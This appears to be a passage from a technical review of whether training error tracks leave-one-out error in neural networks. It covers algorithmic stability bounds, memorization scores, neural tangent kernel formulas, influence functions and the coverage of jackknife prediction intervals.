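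Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022), in *JAWS*, describe the discriminative jackknife as an approximation to the leave-one-out models that the jackknife+ needs. They extend the approach to test data whose inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. They claim a coverage guarantee for their own influence-function version only in the limit, as the sample size or the number of terms grows, and they require a smooth training objective that is strongly convex near the fitted parameters. Alaa and van der Schaar, who proposed the discriminative jackknife, had by then used a different method for sequences. In *Conformal Time-series Forecasting* (2021), they and Stankeviciute used inductive conformal prediction, which takes its residuals from held-out data and needs no leave-one-out models.

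## Whether training error tracks leave-one-out error in neural networks

The argument in *Discriminative Jackknife* concerned stable models, but neural networks often fit all or nearly all of their training labels. A network that fits them all exactly has zero error at every training point, so its training error cannot be higher where its predictions vary more. Its training error can match its leave-one-out error only if it also predicts almost every left-out label correctly.

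### Zero training risk

When a model interpolates, removing a training point raises the loss there from zero to the leave-one-out loss. The same reasoning applies to predictions. Because $f(X_i) = Y_i$, the condition for in-sample stability becomes

$$\mathbb{P}\{|Y_i - f_{-i}(X_i)| \le \varepsilon\} \ge 1 - \nu.$$

The condition now requires a model trained on n − 1 points to predict an unseen label to within ε with probability at least 1 − ν. Noisy labels make that impossible for small ε and ν. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, even someone who knew the true relationship would come within 0.1 of a new label only 8 per cent of the time. For ε = 0.1, ν must therefore be at least 0.92, however large n is.

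The coverage theorem for the naive interval remains true for an interpolating model, but the two stability conditions directly imply a stronger bound. All training residuals are zero, so the widened interval is $f(X_{n+1}) \pm 2\varepsilon$, and the theorem gives it coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. By in-sample stability, $f_{-i}$ predicts an unseen label to within ε with probability at least 1 − ν. By out-of-sample stability, f is within ε of $f_{-i}$ at a new point, also with probability at least 1 − ν. The interval therefore contains the new label with probability at least 1 − 2ν. With ν = 0.01 and α = 0.1, this bound is 98 per cent, while the theorem's is 50 per cent.

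Neural networks that interpolate their training data cannot be uniformly stable, as Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, although they can still be stable on average. Suppose the loss is squared error and two training sets are identical except that one input x is labeled 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Removing that example makes the sets identical, so the algorithm returns the same model for both, with some prediction p at x. An interpolating model trained on either full set has zero loss at x, so removing the example raises the loss there by $p^2$ in one case and $(1-p)^2$ in the other. At least one of these increases is 1/4 or more, whatever the size of the training set.

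Zero training error also does not distinguish good interpolating models from bad ones. Rangamani and colleagues simulated linear regression with 200 training points, 1,000 input variables and no label noise, and compared the minimum-norm fit with other models that also had zero training error. The further a model was from the minimum-norm fit, the higher its test error.

Classifiers are a partial exception because they usually minimize cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability they assign to the correct label and never quite reaches zero. Their training losses can still differ between examples after they classify every one correctly.

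### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Before a network reaches zero training error, its stability depends on how long it has trained. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved bounds on this dependence for stochastic gradient descent, which picks one training example at a time and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on it. They measure stability by replacing an example instead of removing it, and they average the loss over the algorithm's random choices, so their bounds limit the expected gap between training risk and true risk.

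The proof compares two training runs that make the same random choices on datasets differing in one example. Let $\eta_t$ be the size of step t, and suppose that each unit of movement in the parameters changes the loss by at most L and its gradient by at most S.

- At most steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and the step is no larger than 2/S, such a step cannot push the two sets of parameters further apart. If the loss is not convex, it can multiply the distance between them by up to $1 + \eta_t S$.
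- With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. This can add up to $2\eta_t L$ to the distance.

For a convex loss, adding up these effects over T steps gives

$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With a constant step size η and k passes over the data, the bound is $2L^2\eta k$, which does not fall as n grows unless the steps get smaller. If the loss is μ-strongly convex, as it is with a ridge penalty, the bound becomes $2L^2/(\mu n)$ for any training time, provided the steps are small and the parameters stay in a bounded region.

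The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so steps on shared examples can also drive the runs apart. Here the proof relies on the fact that the example that differs usually turns up late. The probability that it has appeared within the first t steps is at most t/n, and until then the runs are identical. If the steps shrink at least as fast as c/t, they are already small when the runs begin to separate. For losses between 0 and 1, and with q = Sc, Hardt and colleagues obtain

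$$\beta \le \frac{1 + 1/q}{n - 1}\,(2cL^2)^{1/(q+1)}\,T^{q/(q+1)}.$$

With n = 50,000 and c = L = 1, the bound for S = 1 is 0.013 after one pass over the data and 0.13 after a hundred. For S = 10, it is 0.44 after one pass and exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, during the third. The bound also requires step sizes that shrink much faster than is common in practice. With constant steps, the same method allows the distance to grow exponentially.

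In experiments, the runs separated far more slowly than that. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same seed, replacing one random training example for one network in each pair. They used three image datasets and a small collection of English text. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew more slowly than linearly with training time. Larger distances went with larger gaps between training and test error, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. But the team did not measure how the loss changed at the replaced example, so the experiments do not show directly how well training error tracks leave-one-out error.

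They also left open whether momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step into the next, makes training less stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) reports that training with momentum is stable.

### Random labels

A year after the stability bounds appeared, Hardt and Recht helped expose the bounds' main weakness. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on images with randomly assigned labels. The table gives their results for a version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

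| Labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | weight decay and random cropping | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | none | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | none | 100% | 9.78% |

The uniform stability constant must hold for every possible dataset, and it bounds the expected gap between training risk and true risk. With random labels the gap is 90 percentage points, so the constant for this training procedure is at least about 0.9. For the true labels, it guarantees only that the error rate is below about 90 per cent, while the actual rate is 14 per cent. The sharper results in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) do not help. They bound the mean squared gap by $16\gamma^2 + 2/n$, where γ is the stability constant for replacing one training example. With γ = 0.9 this bound is about 13, but the squared gap cannot exceed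 1.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the labels. On CIFAR-10, test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as that fraction increased, while the network's training error stayed at zero at every noise level they tried.

The objection does not rule out hypothesis stability or pointwise hypothesis stability, because both depend on the data distribution, which changes when the labels are randomized. But for a network with no training errors, the pointwise constant under the yes-or-no loss equals the expected leave-one-out error, which here is roughly 0.14 for true labels and 0.90 for random ones. The constant differs between the two cases only because it measures test error. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that the weakest form of stability takes the data into account, but that it is equivalent to a bound on the gap between training and test error, and researchers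 have found it hard to use.

Hardt and colleagues offered their bounds as a partial explanation of why large networks generalize. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) rejects any explanation based on uniform stability, but leaves open whether a weaker, data-dependent kind of stability could work. Kuzborskij and Lampert had already derived bounds based on data-dependent stability for stochastic gradient descent. Feldman and Vondrak note that these bounds use stability on average, which does not give a guarantee for nearly every training set.

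### Stability after interpolation

The bounds for stochastic gradient descent become vacuous when the number of steps far exceeds n, which is also when networks tend to reach zero training error. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) therefore ignore the training process and assume a procedure that returns the interpolating network with the smallest sum of squared weights. This also avoids a problem with measuring distances between parameters, since two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions.

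Their networks consist of layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that the whole network is stable under three conditions:

- Some network with weights of limited size could have produced the labels.
- The early layers contain a stable sub-network, meaning that one particular combination of their outputs barely changes when one training example changes.
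- The next layer has a weight matrix of nearly rank one, so it passes on little more than that one number.

The third condition matters because it leaves later layers able to do almost nothing but rescale the number they receive, by one factor if it is positive and another if it is negative. Requiring the smallest weights keeps that number away from zero at the training points, because later layers would need large weights to turn a tiny value into the label.

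The guarantee can be very loose. In an eight-layer network with weight matrices of norm at most 2 and an exactly rank-one matrix in the seventh layer, a change of ε in the sub-network could become a change of about 8,000ε in the prediction.

El Harzli and colleagues also show that a stable sub-network is not enough without the low-rank layer. In their example, a three-layer network trains on two points: (1/2, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1. The smallest weights that fit both points give each coordinate its own path through the network, and the path for the first coordinate multiplies it by 2. If (1/4, 0) replaces (1/2, 0), that path must multiply by 4, and the prediction at (1/2, 0) rises from 1 to 2. The sub-network does not change, because it processes the second coordinate.

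Nobody has proved that trained networks contain a stable sub-network. The theorem also concerns predictions at a new point, so in the terms used here it gives out-of-sample stability. An interpolating network trained with some noisy labels could have this property and still have a large gap between training error and leave-one-out error.

### Memorization scores

Researchers have measured that gap one training point at a time. Feldman defined the memorization score of training point i as

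$$\text{mem}_i = \mathbb{P}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{P}[f_{-i}(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is the rise in expected yes-or-no loss at point i when that point leaves the training set. Averaged over all points and over training sets, it equals the expected gap between the training risk and the true risk (strictly, the true risk with n − 1 points). Some earlier work used the gap itself as a measure of memorization. *SoK* (2023), a review of the subject, calls that definition dated, partly because an average cannot identify which examples a model has memorized.

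Estimating the scores by leaving out one point at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed only a few thousand because they trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data. For each example, they compared the accuracy on that example of the networks that had trained on it with the accuracy of those that had not. Each network leaves out 30 per cent of the examples, so the same runs can be used to estimate all the scores. They used 4,000 runs each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. By their formula, the standard error of each score is at most 0.035 with 4,000 runs.

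On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had scores above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent had scores of at least 0.3. Far fewer MNIST digits had high scores. The average score is the gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-100 networks had a test accuracy of 72.3 per cent, so their average score was about 0.28 if they fitted nearly all of their training labels. These figures come from ResNet50, an architecture from 2015. A more accurate network that still fits its training labels must have a lower average score.

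The gap varies widely between images. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang note that an image's score is typically one minus the accuracy of the models trained without it, because networks fit even the hard examples. Leave-one-out error therefore ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 across images whose training error was close to 0. This is strong evidence that training error does not track leave-one-out error from point to point in such networks.

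An image can have a high memorization score even when the networks trained without it all make the same prediction. If the image has the wrong label, for example, those networks may all predict the true class, and the score is then about 1. The score is only about 0.5 when half of the networks classify the image correctly, although their predictions vary more.

The same runs suggest that networks are far more stable at new points than at removed ones. Feldman and Zhang also estimated how much each training image improved accuracy on each test image. They looked for same-class pairs in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the 18,099 high-scoring training images formed about 1.8 million possible pairs, of which only 1,015 met the second threshold. Removing one of these training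 images therefore greatly changes the network's accuracy on that image but rarely has a comparable effect on a given test image. According to Barber and colleagues' results, this favours the jackknife over the naive interval.

Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. They conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so an image left out of the retraining had still influenced most of the network that classified it.

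### Leave-one-out error through the neural tangent kernel

For extremely wide networks, leave-one-out error can be computed with a formula instead of by retraining. A very wide network trained with small steps behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters. Its predictions are then those of kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which the architecture determines. The leave-one-out formulas for ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation therefore apply.

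Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, extended these formulas to classification accuracy and compared the results with test error. They used the kernel of an infinitely wide five-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The leave-one-out loss and accuracy were close to the test values even with 500 training images, and were very precise estimates of them with 20,000.

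Bachmann and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the 20,000 training labels with random ones. The kernel model can fit any labels exactly, so its training error is zero at every noise level. The leave-one-out error rose with the noise and matched the test error almost perfectly. However, they scored the left-out predictions against the original, clean labels, because the test set was also clean. Someone with only the noisy labels could not do this, and the ordinary leave-one-out error would instead estimate the error on new labels with the same noise, which is higher.

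Leave-one-out error also followed double descent, in which test error rises to a peak when a model is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls as the model grows further. With 5,000 training images and a network whose hidden weights stayed at their random starting values, test error and leave-one-out error both peaked at a width of about 5,000. Bachmann and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out loss at this peak grows at least in proportion to n if the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix point in uniformly random directions. Past the peak, training error is zero at every width, so it does not track the fall in test error.

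They also tested real networks pretrained on ImageNet. They kept all layers but the last, fitted a new last layer to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and repeated this for networks with random weights. Each cell gives test accuracy, then leave-one-out accuracy.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2%, 67.5% | 37.7%, 37.1% |
| AlexNet | 57.6%, 58.2% | 24.2%, 23.7% |
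| VGG16 | 56.6%, 56.8% | 29.3%, 29.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5%, 71.3% | 51.7%, 49.9% |

The largest difference is 1.8 percentage points. The fixed layers here had trained on other images or not at all, so leaving an image out of the last fit removed all of its influence on the network. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut missed nearly all memorization because their fixed layers had already trained on the images being left out. For a network whose layers have all trained on the same data, the last-layer formula gives a leave-one-out error that is far too low.

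Generalized cross-validation can use the same kernel matrix, replacing each point's leverage with the average. This saves little computation, because the individual leverages come from the same matrix, and it ignores differences in leverage between points. Generalized cross-validation also fails for early-stopped gradient descent in linear models, so it may be unreliable for wide networks whose training stops before they fit their labels.

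### Early stopping and regularization

Training error is more likely to track leave-one-out error if something prevents the network from fitting every label. Early stopping can do this, and the bounds of Hardt and colleagues support it because those bounds grow with the number of training steps. However, people usually stop when the error on held-out data no longer improves, which can be too late to keep training error close to leave-one-out error. *SoK* reports evidence that memorization usually comes before overfitting, so a network may have memorized many examples by the time its test error starts to rise.

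Ordinary regularization is often too weak to bring training error close to test error. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, and random cropping of the images. The network made no training errors, but its test error was 11 per cent. Weight decay did prevent another network, AlexNet, from fitting random labels. But with the true labels and the same two regularizers, AlexNet had a training error of 0.1 per cent and a test error of 18.8 per cent.

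Stronger weight decay would work in theory. Hardt and colleagues show that decay at rate μ replaces S with S − μ in their bounds. Once μ exceeds S, each step on a shared example brings the two runs closer. But decay that strong makes the whole training objective convex, and few people would train a network that way.

Differential privacy limits memorization directly. It requires that changing one training example multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^a$, for a chosen a, and training algorithms usually achieve it by adding noise. Feldman and Vondrak point out that the expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, then changes by at most $e^a - 1$. This is 0.105 for a = 0.1, but 1.7 for a = 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't change by more than 1. Measured gaps between training and test error are smaller than such bounds allow, and Feldman describes them as remarkably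 low in private training, even though the networks are less accurate. In one comparison Feldman cites, privacy reduced test accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers.

Feldman's theory explains why accuracy suffers. Suppose the data contain many small groups of similar examples, such as birds of a rare species photographed from an unusual angle. If a group appears only once in the training set, the algorithm cannot tell whether the example is a useless outlier or represents a group that will appear again. Fitting its label is then the better choice. Feldman calculates the effect of not fitting such labels for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the frequency of each group is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their group, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has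 an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. On data like this, an algorithm that keeps training error close to leave-one-out error is less accurate on rare cases.

### A single pass over the data

Language model pretraining often uses most of the text only once, so no example is repeated often enough to be memorized in the usual way. Each example is new to the model just before the update that uses it, and the loss on it at that point is an unbiased estimate of the current model's true risk. The training curve of a single-pass run therefore works like a test loss curve if it records losses before each update.

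The training risk as defined here instead scores the final model on all the examples it has trained on, so the two can differ. For convex losses the difference is provably small. Hardt and colleagues recall a classical result that applies only to a single pass. With a suitable constant step, the parameters averaged over the run have an expected true risk within $DL/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. With the same step and a smooth enough loss, their own stability bound also limits the expected gap between training risk and true risk to about $DL/\sqrt{n}$. For D = L = 1 and n = 10,000, both bounds are 0.01.

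A language model's loss is not convex, so the guarantee after one pass depends on how sharply the loss can curve. In the earlier example, the guarantee was 0.013 for S = 1 and 0.44 for S = 10. An example's position in the run can matter too. When Hardt and colleagues changed an example at the start of each pass on ImageNet, the parameters of the two networks moved apart considerably faster than when they changed one at the end.

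Near-duplicates in the training data weaken the argument even when training makes only one pass. If a near-copy of a passage appeared earlier, the passage's loss before the update underestimates the loss on unfamiliar text. Feldman and Zhang found that when one training image had a very large effect on a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. Leave-one-out error is also too low if copies of the removed passage stay in the training data, because the model has still seen the text.

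## Leave-one-out prediction intervals for neural networks in practice

The coverage guarantees for the jackknife and the jackknife+ assume that the network is retrained without each training point in turn. The small image classifier in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) takes about three to five minutes to train on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 using one graphics processor, so retraining it 50,000 times would take between 100 and 175 days. Practical methods either refit the network fewer times or estimate the results of the refits, and in the second case the coverage depends on the estimates.

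### Fewer refits

The tournament proof for the jackknife+ still works if only K randomly chosen training points enter the tournament with the test point, while the others stay in every training set. These K + 1 points are exchangeable, so K refits are enough for coverage of at least 1 − 2α. For a 90 per cent target, 99 refits guarantee at least 80 per cent coverage however large the dataset is. But the interval then depends on only 99 residuals, so its coverage varies more from one training set to the next.

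The jackknife+-after-bootstrap of Kim, Xu and Barber obtains leave-one-out models from an ensemble without any refits. Each network trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, and any given point is missing from about 37 per cent of these samples. The average of the networks trained without that point serves as its leave-one-out model. The coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α carries over, but strictly only if the number of networks is random. With 40 networks, about 15 contribute to each leave-one-out average. Each network trains on only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

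### The influence function

The cheapest substitute estimates all the leave-one-out models from the trained network alone, as the discriminative jackknife does. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss at training point i with parameters θ, and H for the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the average training loss. Reducing the weight of point i by ε means minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

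Setting ε = 1/n removes the point. The derivation has three steps:

1. At the minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient of the average loss equals $\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i(\theta_\varepsilon)$.
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives $H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla\ell_i(\theta)$.
3. Following this rate of change in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n gives

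$$\theta_{-i} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

This is almost one step of Newton's method on the remaining n − 1 examples, except that the Hessian H still includes point i.

In least squares, the true Newton step gives the exact leave-one-out residual, while the influence function only approximates it. If point i has leverage $h_i$ and training residual $e_i$, its leave-one-out residual is $e_i/(1 - h_i)$, which the influence function estimates as $(1 + h_i)e_i$. The two are close when the leverage is small. For the five points with labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, the leave-one-out residual at input 10 is 10, but the influence function estimates it as 1.23.

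This error lowers coverage. With half as many weights as data points, every leverage is about 1/2, so the influence function multiplies each training residual by 1.5 instead of 2. At a 90 per cent target, a jackknife interval built from these estimates covers about 78 per cent of new labels, compared with 59 per cent for the naive interval.

The method fails for a model that interpolates. Under squared loss, an example with zero error has zero gradient, so the formula predicts that removing it changes nothing. Every estimated leave-one-out residual is then zero, and so is the width of the interval. Adding higher-order terms doesn't help in a linear model. The minimum-norm fit passes through every label as long as each example has positive weight, so it stays the same until a weight reaches zero, and then it jumps. All the derivatives with respect to the weight are therefore zero, and the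 Taylor series converges to the wrong value. In the earlier example with two points, the leave-one-out residuals were −1/2 and 2, but the series gives 0 for both.

### Why large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Both assumptions hold for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that large networks usually stop training at parameters that are not even a stationary point, and that H is then singular or has negative eigenvalues, which leaves the formula undefined. H is also too large to use directly, since it has $10^{14}$ entries for a network with 10 million parameters.

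The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G drops the curvature of the network itself and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The damping term λI makes the sum invertible. An iterative solver then approximates the product of the inverse and the gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same fix for language models.

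### Tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining. They first used the Iris flower data and a network small enough that they could compute H exactly. The estimated and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. When they widened the hidden layer from 8 units to 50, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

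For larger networks, they chose one test image and removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from shallowest to deepest. The first figure in each pair is for the test image with the highest loss, and the second is for one with a typical loss.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
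| Small convolutional network | 0.87, 0.82 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51, 0.29 | 0.69, 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26, 0.35 | 0.42, 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.36, 0.09 |

Weight decay did not always help. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss image was 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the retraining itself was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of the two images fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

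These tests may also make the method look better than it is, because Basu and colleagues retrained by continuing from the trained network for about 6 per cent of the original number of steps, rather than starting from scratch. They report that the two approaches gave similar results where they checked, but Bae, Ng and colleagues found large differences between them in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022).

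### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula describes a different experiment from retraining. It starts from the trained network, its damping term holds the parameters near their current values, and training had not converged, so further training would change the network even with all the data. The other two are approximation errors, one from linearization and one from the solver. In every network they tried, from small regression models to a two-layer language model, the first three parts contributed more to the mismatch than the other two.

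They then defined the proximal Bregman response, the quantity that influence functions do approximate. To compute it for squared loss, one replaces every training label with the trained network's prediction, pushes the output at the removed example away from its label, and penalises any change in the parameters. The table gives rank correlations on MNIST between influence estimates and three versions of the true change in test loss.

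| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued from the trained network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative. Still, all five correlations with retraining from scratch are close to zero.

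Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile, but that they estimate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, and that this response is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. It is unsuitable for prediction intervals. Under squared loss, the push at the removed example is proportional to its training residual, so if that residual is zero, the response leaves the network unchanged. Even a perfect estimate of the response would therefore give the naive interval for a network that fits every label.

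The original formula still has a poor reputation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that the formula performs poorly in practice and presents the proximal Bregman response as the remedy.

### Differentiating through training

A more accurate approach treats the whole training run as a function of the example weights and differentiates it step by step, from the final prediction back to the initial parameters. It doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it doesn't invert the Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes this derivative exactly. To test it, they removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the predicted test losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for earlier methods, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a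 language model they fine-tuned on instructions.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test over several seeds. On CIFAR-10, the exact method scored 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it scored above 0.99 in both cases.

Each backward pass covers only one prediction, so Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by estimating the effects on 500 predictions from fewer passes. With 100 passes, their best method scored 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the language model. Methods that use only the final network need even less computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports scores between 0.14 and 0.34 for its own method on a small GPT-2, depending on how much storage it uses. Its test removes half the data instead of 1 per cent.

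For the jackknife+, one backward pass estimates the predictions of all n leave-one-out models at a new input. But the residuals require a separate prediction for each training point, and so n passes. Each pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so retraining the network n times would take less.

It is also unclear whether the high scores would carry over to residuals. Both teams measured losses on test examples after removing hundreds of images, or dozens of text passages, at once. A leave-one-out residual measures the error at a single example after removing only that example. Removal has its largest effect there, and a straight-line estimate is most likely to fail. In the linear interpolation example, the exact derivative is zero, so the estimate is useless. Nickl and colleagues compared estimates with retraining at the removed examples, but they mainly report that the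 estimates ranked the effects in roughly the right order, and a prediction interval also depends on the sizes of those effects.

### Random seeds

Two networks trained on identical data can differ more than two whose data differ by one example. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed, which determined the initial weights, the order of the data and the random image distortions. Average accuracy was 94.4 per cent. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs, so there is a 46 per cent chance that exactly one of two runs classifies it correctly.

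Noise of this size hides most leave-one-out effects. If removing a training image lowered the accuracy on that test image by one percentage point, one would need about 18,500 runs with the training image and as many without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores for the same example are inconsistent across seeds, and proposes to define influence by how easily one can tell apart the results of training with and without the example.

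Averaging over seeds gives a stable estimate of the effect of removing a training point but can miss part of that effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression example with a single input in which removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

Using the same seed for both networks, as Elisseeff and colleagues recommend, may not remove the noise. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights can produce as much variation as a new seed, though this depended on the length of training. Leaving out an example disturbs training more than changing one bit. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by modifying the training procedure so that small changes in the data have smooth effects, and they acknowledge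 that many standard procedures lack this property.

For the theory of coverage, seeds matter in two ways:

- **Symmetry.** A random order of the data keeps training symmetric in distribution, whereas a fixed seed can give the example in one position a different role from the others. The jackknife+ keeps its guarantee of 1 − 2α if every refit uses a new, independent seed.
- **Stability.** With independent seeds, out-of-sample stability has to absorb the seed noise. Jordan cites evidence that two runs disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong, here 5.6 per cent. If the predictions of a regression network moved by more than ε that often, ν would be 0.056, and the jackknife's guarantee at a 90 per cent target would fall to 43 per cent.

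The actual coverage need not fall like this. Across Jordan's runs, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but nearly all of that came from the limited size of the test set, and the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracy was only 0.033 points. A new seed changes which images the network gets wrong but hardly changes how many. If the same holds for the sizes of errors in regression, leave-one-out residuals from different seeds have almost the same distribution as the final network's errors, so their quantile still gives about the right interval width. Unstable training is an exception. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large on a small dataset, true accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

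### Measured coverage

Barber and colleagues' tests of the jackknife+ on real data showed that exact refitting works for small networks. Most uncertainty methods for deep learning have no coverage guarantee. Kompa, Snoek and Beam tested such methods on nine standard regression datasets, with a target coverage of 95 per cent, in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020). The table shows their results averaged over the datasets. Widths are in standard deviations of the training labels, so if the labels were normal, an interval that ignored the inputs would need a width of about 3.9 to reach the target.

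| Method | Average coverage | Lowest and highest | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 63% | 39%, 92% | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% | 36%, 92% | 0.81 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 18% | 9%, 27% | 0.19 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 91%, 98% | 1.55 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 96% | 86%, 99% | 1.29 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 89%, 99.9% | 1.86 |
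| Linear regression | 94% | 90%, 96% | 2.23 |

Variational inference approximates a probability distribution over the network's weights, and a Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that does not use a neural network. The ensembles did badly largely for the same reason as in Alaa and van der Schaar's comparison, which is that their intervals did not account for label noise. Each interval ran from the 2.5 to the 97.5 per cent quantile of the 40 networks' predictions.

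The comparison shows that good average coverage can hide poor coverage on single datasets. For example, last-layer variational inference covered only 86 per cent of labels on the wine quality data. The comparison includes no jackknife, conformal or held-out method, so it doesn't show how much those would improve on variational inference.

Coverage also fell when the test data differed from the training data. Kompa and colleagues tested ensembles that gave sets of possible digits for MNIST images. The sets included the right digit 99.8 per cent of the time on ordinary test images, but 52 per cent on average when they rotated the images. The average set grew from 1.04 digits to 2.09, far too little to maintain coverage. The jackknife's guarantees assume that test and training data come from the same distribution, so they don't apply to such changes.

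### Holding out data

The obvious alternative to all these approximations is to take the residuals from held-out data. This requires only one fit and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any network and any seed, but it leaves less data for training.

Holding out data for calibration barely raises the error when the dataset is large. In Jordan's experiments, cutting the CIFAR-10 training set to a fifth of its size raised the error from 5.6 to about 12.5 per cent. If error follows a power law between those sizes, holding out 1,000 of the 50,000 images raises it by about 0.06 percentage points, less than half the standard deviation of test accuracy between seeds. With 1,000 held-out residuals, the coverage for a given training set varies around a 90 per cent target with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

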